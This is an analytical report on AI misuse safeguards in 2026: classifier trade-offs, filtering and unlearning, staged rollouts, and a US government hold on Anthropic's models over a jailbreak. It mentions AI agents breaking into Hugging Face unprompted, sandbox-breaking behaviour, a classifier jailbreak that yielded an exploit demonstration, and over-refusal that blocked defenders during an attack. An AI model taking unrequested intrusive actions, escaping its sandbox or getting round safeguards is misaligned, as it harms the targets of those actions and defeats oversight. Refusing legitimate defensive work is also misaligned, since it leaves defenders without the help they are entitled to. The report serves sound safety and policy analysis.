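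Whether the stricter classifier is worth using depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a wrong block loses the user two minutes, because a weaker model answers instead and its answer is slightly worse. Users then lose 111 hours for each additional dangerous request the stricter classifier catches. If one missed request in 100 leads to an extortion attack that takes up 50,000 hours of a hospital's staff time, each missed request leads to an average loss of 500 hours, and the stricter classifier is clearly better. If it is one in 1,000, the average loss is 50 hours, and the first classifier is better. The developer has no good way of knowing which rate is right.

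The fallback model matters a lot in this calculation. If wrongly blocked users got a flat refusal and lost 20 minutes each, they would lose 1,110 hours for each extra catch, and the stricter classifier would not be worth it in either case. In biology, the worst outcome would do so much more harm than a hospital shutdown that even a tiny chance of it can justify thousands of wrong blocks.

The stricter classifier is more useful against someone who keeps trying than it looks when judged on single requests. Over 50 independent attempts, an extortionist has about a 39% chance of getting past the first classifier at least once, but only a 5% chance of getting past the stricter one.

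Wrong blocks also fall mostly on a few people, such as security engineers, who may see several a day. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK said that legitimate security prompts set off Fable 5's safeguards significantly more often than the 5% Anthropic had reported, and that ordinary terms such as "CVE", the label for a publicly listed flaw, were often enough to trigger them. Both claims can be right, because Anthropic's 5% is the share of all sessions that had a handover and doesn't measure how often the classifiers interrupt security professionals.

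For some of these users, a wrong block does far more harm than a delay of a few minutes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused. It turned to an open-weight Chinese model instead, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*. A classifier does not make anyone safer if it drives defenders to models without safeguards during an attack.

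### How Anthropic loosened the blocks

Anthropic was most cautious about biology. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could help well-funded expert teams develop new biological weapons, so it launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Good and bad purposes are hard to tell apart in biology. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

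On 7 August the company announced an update that cut biology handovers by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the rules that define forbidden content, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now explain a patient's lab results or help a doctor with clinical work. It still passed questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists could not use it for research.

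Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. Part of the drop came from a change in the rules. Fable 5.1 may search source code, the human-readable form of a program, for flaws, but it may not write exploits or look for flaws in compiled software, the machine-readable form that companies usually sell. Anthropic reasons that defenders normally have the source code and attackers often don't. This argument is weaker for open-source software, whose code attackers can read as easily as anyone.

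A better argument for the change comes from an Anthropic test in which models had to find a new flaw in an up-to-date open-source program and then exploit it. Mythos 5.1 found flaws in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5, which anyone could already use to search source code, found them in 79.4%. But Mythos 5.1 took full control of 17 targets, compared with 4 for Opus 5. Letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find flaws therefore added little risk, while letting them use it to write exploits would have added a lot.

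The argument for leaving a model's ability to find flaws unblocked may not last. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. As this gap grows, so does the risk of leaving the ability unblocked.

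In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If the two cyber reductions applied to the same users, someone who had 100 cyber requests blocked on Fable 5 would have about 16 blocked on Fable 5.2. Pogorelec also reported that Anthropic said the safeguards were as robust as before.

Outsiders can easily notice when classifiers block fewer requests, but can't easily tell whether the classifiers also miss more attacks. The classifiers on Fable 5.1 got the maximum score on Anthropic's own set of harmful examples, which shows that they recognise known kinds of misuse. That score is much weaker evidence that they would catch jailbreaks nobody has invented yet.

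Anthropic also had a commercial reason to loosen the blocks. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his customers wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). The safeguards also lowered Fable's measured performance, which makes it look worse to customers who compare products by test scores. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos scored 60.9%.

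Neither pressure proves that Anthropic loosened the classifiers too far. Starting with very broad blocks and then narrowing them seems the right order, because a mistaken block is the only kind of mistake a developer can correct later. This does mean that a model's early public versions will be the most annoying. Dianne Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, told Axios that the launch settings were "deliberately more conservative".

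### How OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI faced a similar choice in September, when it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for hacking, and gave different groups different amounts of cyber ability. A small group of testers got the full version. Forlini reported that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, they included the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, but the company would not name the organisations. Customers in the Daybreak programme could use Astra for common defensive tasks but not to develop exploits, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were due to get the model within days, without its most advanced cyber functions.

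Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers outside the model. OpenAI uses classifiers too, but for Astra it put more effort into training the model itself to refuse. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that Astra doesn't refuse still have to get past the classifiers, so the two layers together should stop more than either does alone, though how much more depends on whether the same tricks work against both.

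According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained Astra so that it can refuse a wider range of requests from users OpenAI has flagged as high risk. Varying strictness by account could greatly reduce the number of wrong blocks. In the Heron example, the developer could use the first classifier for most customers and the stricter one for a suspicious few. But this works only if the developer can identify those few, and an extortionist with a new account and a stolen credit card may look like any other customer.

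Another set of checks covers dangerous actions that no user requested. A monitor examines Astra's reasoning and actions and stops work that looks unauthorised. In ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the user may then be able to review the action and let it continue. For customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. This monitor needs a lot of computing power, but it addresses the danger that the Hugging Face break-in exposed, which a classifier designed only to detect malicious users would miss.

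### Removing the ability instead

Blocking an ability leaves it in the model, where an attacker may still be able to reach it. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic acknowledges that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such attackers were prioritizing this.

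A developer can try to make sure that the model lacks the dangerous ability. One way is to filter documents on the dangerous subject out of the training data. Another is unlearning, which means training a finished model further so that it loses its knowledge of that subject.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering on language models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. It lowered the models' scores on proxy tests of biological weapons knowledge about as much as existing safeguards added after training.

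Filtering is much harder to undo, however. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites recent work finding that reversing it takes orders of magnitude more computing power. Suppose a thief needs one day of further training to restore an ability that the developer unlearned. If reversing filtering takes 100 times as much computing power, the same thief needs more than three months. A 2026 study by Rathi and Radford, which the paper also cites, found that filtering reduced ability in the targeted subject more in larger models, up to 1.8 billion parameters. That is encouraging, but the leading models are far larger.

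Filtering training data leaves a serious gap, because the models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous knowledge when somebody put it in the prompt. Someone who stole such a model could therefore give it virology papers or connect it to a search engine. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking, a method applied after training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous content, helped to close this gap. The paper recommends using both methods as complementary defences.

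| Method | When the developer applies it | Can vetted users still get the ability? | What happens if the weights leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | While people use the model | Yes, the developer turns the classifier off for them | The protection disappears at once |
| Trained refusals | After the main training | Yes, from a version trained to refuse less | Further training removes them cheaply |
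| Unlearning | After the main training | Only from a copy made before the unlearning | The protection remains at first, but is much cheaper to undo than filtering |
| Data filtering | Before the main training | Only from a separate model | The protection lasts longest, but supplied documents can get round it |

Heron's developer discovered the danger a week after training ended, too late to use filtering without training the model again from the start. Unlearning is possible at that point, but it would give the public version little protection against theft. Classifiers are the only method in the table that lets the developer open a finished model to the public, keep the full version for the hospital engineer, and change the rules the following week.

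Filtering also works poorly against hacking, because writing an exploit draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming. Even if a developer deleted every document about exploits, the model could still work out how to write them. Similarly, in biology, Anthropic's Mythos models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic never explicitly trained them for that task.

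Biology is still the more promising field for filtering, since much of the dangerous knowledge is specialised and most customers never need it. Some developers already filter the training data for biological models. The data for Evo 2, which works with genomes, leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for the open version of the protein model ESM3 leaves out many viral proteins. Filtering is the best of the four protections for a model whose weights will be public. For a model that stays on the developer's computers, it would be a useful backup to the classifiers, but the developer would have to train a separate model for the vetted scientists who need what the filter removed.

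## What can a staged rollout reveal before general release?

A few weeks of use by selected customers can reveal a model's common faults, such as blocking harmless work or doing things nobody asked for. It reveals very little about how well the safeguards will withstand criminals, because a developer that vets its first customers well has hardly any criminals among them. In 2026, OpenAI and Google each released a new model to selected users first and to the general public 13 days later. Neither company appears to have published what results it required from the first group before general release.

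### What makes a rollout staged

Releasing a model late, or to a few customers at a time, only makes the release slower. In a staged rollout, the developer decides in advance who gets access at each step, what it will measure, which results allow it to move on and which make it go back. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, has finished its new classifiers and draws up this plan:

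| Step | Who gets Heron | What the developer measures | Moves on if | Goes back if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 20 companies, with the public safeguards switched on | Harmless requests blocked; actions nobody requested | Fewer than 1% of harmless requests are blocked, and engineers can explain every unrequested action | Heron damages a customer's system |
| Four weeks | 1% of ordinary accounts, chosen at random | The same, plus attempted misuse and how often it works | The developer has closed every universal jailbreak within two days | Someone uses Heron in a real attack |
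| No end date | Everyone | The same | There is no further step | A universal jailbreak stays open for more than two days |

The numbers are invented, but writing them down early makes them harder to relax later. By the end of the second week, the sales staff will have promised customers a date, and people who need the model to pass will accept almost any result. If the plan allows the classifiers to block 1% and they block 3%, the developer has to fix them or openly change its plan. Publishing the rule also lets outsiders check whether the model met it.

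The developer can reverse a step because Heron runs on its own computers, but doing so becomes more disruptive with every step. A hospital that has built Heron into its nightly security checks will be worse off if access ends in the third week than if it had never had access. Customers in an early step should therefore know that they may lose the model at short notice.

### GPT-5.6 Sol: 26 June to 9 July

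On 26 June OpenAI announced three models: Sol, its most capable; Terra, a cheaper one; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. It restricted all three to a small group of partners. Sol was below Critical on OpenAI's cyber scale, but the US government had asked for the restriction while officials worked out the review process President Trump had ordered earlier that month. OpenAI also said it was unsure how people might use Sol, which it considered a large step up in ability.

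That uncertainty is a good reason to restrict Sol but a weak one to restrict Terra. OpenAI described Terra as roughly equal to GPT-5.5, which its customers already had, so restricting Terra probably avoided little risk.

About 20 customers got access, compared with the roughly 50 organisations that Anthropic's Project Glasswing started with. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, but ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) described them as customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name the customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed the release with the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, two days before the announcement.

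The partners could use the models in Codex or connect them to their own software, but could not use them in ChatGPT. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, approved organisations could also use versions with relaxed safeguards.

OpenAI said it wanted to learn whether the safeguards constrained misuse and whether honest users could still do their normal work reliably and efficiently. It warned partners that the safeguards might refuse legitimate requests, and that some answers would take longer because the system would pause for a further check. A trial with twenty companies is a good way to see how the safeguards affect normal work, since a tester can't easily imitate the variety of work that a bank or a software firm sends to a model in a fortnight.

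But in its announcement, OpenAI promised wider release in the coming weeks without setting criteria for it, such as how many wrong blocks would be too many or what discovery would extend the preview. On its help page, OpenAI told customers it had not announced a date for general availability. When the preview ended on 9 July, outsiders couldn't tell whether Sol had passed a test or the government had simply stopped objecting.

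After general release, ChatGPT users needed a paid plan to use Sol, according to a version of OpenAI's help page from after the September launch of GPT-6. The highest reasoning settings were limited to plans above Plus, and free users got Luna.

OpenAI argued that a government access process like this should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. I think the objection is fair when a preview has no criteria for general release, because a company that doesn't know what it must show can't speed up its release by doing better safety work.

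### Gemini 4 Argon: 30 September to 13 October

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September but withheld it from the public to avoid misuse by hackers. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote in a statement quoted by Hürriyet Daily News that "safely releasing frontier capabilities at this level requires a phased approach." Google planned to collect testers' feedback before a wide release and was voluntarily giving the US government early access.

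The first users of Gemini 4 Argon outside Google were the members of the company's Fairwind Program for cybersecurity defenders. According to *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026), the programme had opened on 3 September with a smaller model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and signed up more than 650 organisations in under four weeks. Thousands of Google employees were also using Argon. Google was still strengthening safeguards meant to stop the public from using the model for cyberattacks or weapons development.

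Defenders benefited quickly. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Google said Argon had found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals around the world.

Google gave the order of the next steps, but not their timing. Kanchwala, in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, reported that wider access would begin with paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's most expensive consumer plan. Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, found no date more precise than "soon" and wrote that access would widen once Google was convinced that the model was robust enough. Google does not appear to have published a measurable standard for robustness, so only Google could tell when Argon was ready.

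On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. According to Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, subscribers to either AI Ultra or the cheaper AI Pro plan got access in the Gemini app and Google Search's AI Mode. Schenck had expected the first public step to reach only the top tier. Google seems to have combined two steps into one. That may have been reasonable, but a company following a published plan would have had to explain the change.

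Argon's first stage was also flawed because it couldn't show whether the public guardrails blocked too much or too little. Riley reported that Fairwind members and Google's own teams used a version with the cyber guardrails removed. Defenders need such a version, and it let Google see what the model could do on real software. But ordinary customers were probably the first to use the public guardrails in their daily work, and by then the rollout had reached its main public step.

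Google did examine the guardrails in other ways. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on independent outside testing, how well the safeguards cover dangerous requests, and how well they resist jailbreaks, though tests like these can't replace ordinary use.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the first 20 companies to use Heron run 100,000 sessions in 13 days, and nobody reports an incident. The developer wants to know how often incidents could still occur after general release.

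If each session independently has a chance *p* of an incident, the chance of no incidents in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no incidents in *n* sessions. Setting e^(−*pn*) equal to 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

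After 100,000 clean sessions, the upper bound on the incident rate is 3 in 100,000. If the true rate equals that bound, 100 million public sessions would produce about 3,000 incidents. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but there are too few clean sessions to establish that. To lower the bound to 1 in 100 million, the developer would need 300 million clean sessions, three times as many as the public would run.

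Even this calculation is too favourable, partly because the sessions are not independent. A company that sends Heron the same job every night is repeating nearly the same test. If all the sessions from each company were alike, the 100,000 sessions would amount to only 20 observations, one per company. They would show only that probably fewer than 14% of similar companies would have an incident. Real sessions fall somewhere between this extreme and full independence. For the same number of sessions, a developer learns more from many varied customers than from a few large ones, which favours Google's 650 organisations over OpenAI's 20.

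The bound also holds only if every incident is noticed. If the developer's monitoring and its customers together catch only half of all incidents, the bound doubles to 6 in 100,000, or 6,000 incidents in 100 million sessions.

A much bigger problem is that the vetted users don't represent the people who will use Heron later. Suppose that after general release one session in 10,000 comes from someone trying to misuse the model, and that 5% of those attempts succeed. In 100 million sessions, that means 10,000 attempts and 500 successes. If the 20 companies made no attempts, they would have recorded no incidents, even if the classifiers stopped nothing and all 10,000 later attempts succeeded. The rule of three bounds the incident rate only among people like the first users, so it doesn't bound what the extortionist can do.

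A million clean sessions from the same companies would lower the bound for honest users to 3 in a million but would still contain no evidence about attackers.

### Faults that early users find, and faults they miss

The table shows how four kinds of fault would appear under these assumptions. The rates are again invented for the example.

| Fault | Rate after general release | Expected in 100,000 early sessions | Expected in 100 million public sessions |
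|---|---|---|---|
| A classifier blocks harmless work | 1 in 100 sessions | 1,000 | 1 million |
| The model does something nobody requested | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 10,000 |
| A rare accident, such as deleting a company's backups | 1 in 1 million | 0.1 | 100 |
| Someone misuses the model successfully | 1 in 200,000 | About 0 | 500 |

Early stages are a very good way to find harmless requests that the classifier wrongly blocks. A thousand examples are enough to estimate the rate of wrong blocks closely and to see which kinds of request trigger them. The estimate will be off if the first users are unusual. Security firms, for instance, send many more borderline requests than the public does.

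A staged rollout also reveals operational failures quickly, if early users have the same product as everyone else. A second check that takes two seconds in the laboratory may take a minute when 20 companies use it at once. OpenAI could use its preview to test for such failures in Codex and in customers' own software, but not in ChatGPT, where most people would use the model.

A staged rollout can reveal common accidents if the early users give the model long and complicated work. Google's employees did this with Argon, which can produce up to 1 million tokens in one answer, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. Riley reported that teams had its agents moving old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors, in projects as large as an operating system kernel of over 800,000 lines. Separate monitors followed the model's reasoning and actions and could stop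 it if it went beyond what the user intended. Those stops are worth measuring early in a rollout because a developer can count them and investigate each one.

Whether early users see a rare accident depends on luck. In the table, they have about a 10% chance of seeing the one-in-a-million accident even once. Some accidents also happen only under conditions that no customer creates. Nobody could have expected 20 companies using Sol in the ordinary way to uncover the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose in OpenAI's own large-scale tests.

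To learn about deliberate misuse, the developer has to arrange the attacks itself. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time (measured in Nvidia's A100 chips) for automated red-teaming of the GPT-5.6 models, looking for universal jailbreaks, and outside experts were to continue their attacks during the preview. A developer learns far more about criminal misuse from these attacks than from the partners' clean sessions, though it still can't learn how many people will try the attacks that work.

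Heron's second step, with 1% of ordinary accounts chosen at random, would come closer to measuring that. A random sample of the public includes some dishonest people, and the developer can watch what they try while the number of users is still small, although a few of them may succeed. Determined attackers will also be underrepresented. An extortionist who uses a jailbreak during the trial, while the developer is watching closely, will probably see it blocked within days, so he has a good reason to save it for general release, when his requests will be hidden among millions of others.

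## What happened when the US government imposed a hold?

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to cut off every customer from its two strongest models, three days after their launch. The department acted because of a jailbreak of Fable 5, though Anthropic later found that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak had made possible. The department dropped its order after 18 days. It did not publish its evidence, and a lawsuit against the order ended before any court decided whether export law gave the department this power.

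### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to its Glasswing partners on Tuesday, 9 June. It had already given officials a preview and worked with them to reduce the risks, according to *License to model* (2026), an analysis by the law firm HSF Kramer. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had even approved the release (carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

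On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials about the jailbreak his researchers had found. It got Fable 5 to point out software flaws and write one exploit demonstration. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to want the model withdrawn. Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, wrote that it was unclear whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative or because the government had asked for its opinion.

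Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly told him that he was making a bad decision. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company got 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before about a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them. Both accounts of the timing could be right if the 90 minutes came at the end of the calls, but they still differ on how much warning Anthropic had.

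At 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. The company now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026).

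The order took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans whom the order did not cover. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

| Period in 2026 | Customers with Fable 5 | Customers with Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 June | The general public | Glasswing partners |
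| 12 to 26 June | None | None |
| 26 to 30 June | None | Over 100 US companies and federal agencies, as Anthropic restored their access |
| From 1 July | The general public | Approved US organisations, while Anthropic worked with the government to add its other partners |

### The government's case

Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. He did not say which military uses he had in mind. The government did not publish his letter, but Reuters described a copy it had seen on 15 June, and Bloomberg published the text the next day.

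David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, explained the order more fully in a post on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak of the guardrails that separate Fable from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government acted "reluctantly". Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* also reports his complaint that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon and had then put a consumer product ahead of safety. In Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official similarly blamed Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns.

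Sacks had a point about consistency. Anthropic had spent April warning about a model's hacking ability, so it should have expected officials to take a reported bypass seriously in June. But a 90-minute deadline, if there was one, would have left no time to train and test a better classifier, so Anthropic could only have withdrawn the model or refused.

Other officials described the purpose differently. One told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop*, 2026). That is a sensible reason to hold back a model that is good at hacking, but fixing one jailbreak would not address it. By Monday there was a third version. A source familiar with the administration's thinking said that ending the hold might simply come down to "an attitude fix" at Anthropic (another Axios report,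 quoted in Willison, 2026).

The officials' hurry would be easy to defend if they had good evidence that a foreign government was already using the jailbreak. Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had used it, but Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

The order had few prominent supporters outside the officials who imposed it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it, but as proof that he had been right to push Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Earlier in 2026, his department had declared the company a supply-chain risk because it would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Sacks denied that the order was connected to that dispute, but Hegseth's remark made the denial harder to believe.

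A post on the forum LessWrong, *American government takes down Claude Fable*, made a better argument for worrying about Fable, although its author also distrusted the administration's unilateral methods. Anthropic relied heavily on testers having found no universal jailbreak, but an attacker may not need one, because he could build a jailbreak for the particular system he wants to break into and switch to another when it stops working. According to the post, nobody outside Anthropic had tested whether all the company's layers of defence would stop such an attacker.

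### What Anthropic and security experts answered

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, that Lutnick's letter contained no specific details of the security concern. The government had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and said that the flaws it exposed were few, minor and already known.

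Over the following two weeks, Anthropic studied Amazon's report with Amazon and the government. It found that eight other models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit demonstration. Turning off Fable 5 therefore didn't keep this help from anyone willing to download Kimi.

This is strong evidence that the examples in Amazon's report were harmless, but weaker evidence about the jailbreak itself, which might also have worked on harder tasks. The best check would be to try the jailbreak on a task that only a Mythos-class model can do. Anthropic concluded that the jailbreak exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it did not describe such a test.

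Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be using. It believes no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that one narrow bypass justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments". According to Axios, as cited by Nolan, an administration official replied that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos, so jailbreaking them mattered less. The official said future models that reached Mythos's level would have to go through the government before release.

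The official's reply would have exempted the models then on sale, but it doesn't help much with later ones. Every leading developer was going to reach Mythos's level, and OpenAI was already close with GPT-5.5. If the government had required each new model at that level to be free of even narrow jailbreaks, it would have had to stop them all.

Many security professionals agreed with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief now at the AI security company Corridor, led an open letter asking Lutnick and the National Cyber Director to lift the order. More than 80 executives and experts had signed by 15 June, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. The number later passed 100, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*.

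Stamos had read an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond what other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. He told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, ABC News reported. He could hardly speak for the whole industry, and people who defend networks naturally want the best tools. But his technical claim matches what Anthropic found, and the government published nothing to rebut it.

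Other critics objected to the procedure. The June executive order had explicitly avoided mandatory approval of new models, but R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argued that the government had now imposed it without publishing any criteria. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that developers would become less open with the government about their models. This danger is real, because Anthropic had shown officials the model before launch, and other companies may share less if early cooperation doesn't protect them from a sudden shutdown.

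Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model if tests by qualified third parties showed unacceptable risks, with protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days before the order, he had called for such tests to be mandatory, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Lutnick's order blocked a model, but no independent tester had publicly confirmed the risk, and Anthropic had no hearing before the order took effect.

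### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. Wingrove and Metz (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, took part in talks with Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, which helped reduce friction.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote that these efforts had produced "significant progress", and he allowed certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 stayed offline.

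Mythos 5, which had no cyber safeguards, therefore returned before Fable, which did. This makes some sense, since the government knew exactly who would be using Mythos 5, but it also makes the original order look odd. Amazon's jailbreak bypassed Fable's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had no cyber safeguards to bypass, so the jailbreak can't explain why approved defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks. A general fear of foreign access might explain it, because many Glasswing partners were outside the United States.

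The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on sale the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic said the few answers that still got through weren't detailed enough to help an attacker. Testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had examined the safeguards, and Anthropic had made four commitments to the government:

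- For models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help them test both.
- It will tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the new safeguards so that officials can test them independently.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government testing.
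- It will work with the government and its competitors towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Lutnick described the bargain similarly but more briefly. He said Anthropic would look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

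Only the classifier made Fable 5 itself harder to misuse in the way Amazon had reported. The commitments mostly concern later models and later jailbreaks. CAISI's verdict is surprising because Anthropic says the testers thought both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, so if Anthropic reported its view correctly, the department's own experts thought highly of the old safeguards, which the department had treated as inadequate.

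Outsiders therefore can't tell what persuaded the government. It may have been the classifier, the commitments, the better relationship or the pressure from industry. Officials never announced that they had finished strengthening their own systems, although one official had made finishing that work the condition for ending the hold. Another developer in the same position would learn from the episode that negotiating helps, but not how good its safeguards have to be.

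Anthropic similarly concluded that companies and governments had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so it began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It also set up a programme that lets security researchers submit new jailbreaks of Fable 5, and a team to watch for such reports around the clock.

### Why export law was a poor fit

Export controls restrict which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the country or reach foreigners. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a company a private "is informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for certain transactions. This is fast because BIS doesn't have to consult the public first. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal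 Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Nobody had used one to control the use of an AI model.

Lutnick relied partly on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets BIS require a licence when a product might end up with military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. That rule is a reasonable basis for stopping a sale to a Chinese front company, but a strange one for cutting off ordinary users in countries such as Norway. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

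It isn't clear that using Fable 5 involves an export. The weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls, so a user in Oslo receives answers but never a copy of the model. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the US House passed a bill to bring remote access under export law. The bill would have been unnecessary if the law already covered remote access.

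Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the order had at least a plausible legal framework. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Model weights look like technology in the legal sense, and an individual answer might too, if it contains information needed to build something that export law controls. But ordinary users never receive the weights, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole without mentioning particular kinds of answer.

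The government could also have pointed to distillation, since a foreign laboratory could train its own model on Fable's answers. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that this probably wouldn't have worked. Giving a foreigner in the US the machine-readable version of a program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct part of the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make access to Fable an export. The essay adds that export rules exempt software already widely available, which might have given Anthropic another defence.

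Nationality is also a bad way to decide who is dangerous. If the government had sent this letter to the developer of Heron, the imaginary hacking model, a Canadian engineer on a work visa defending an Ohio hospital would need a licence to use it, but an American extortionist wouldn't. The order kept both foreigners and Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart. Rozenshtein noticed that a ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could also exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

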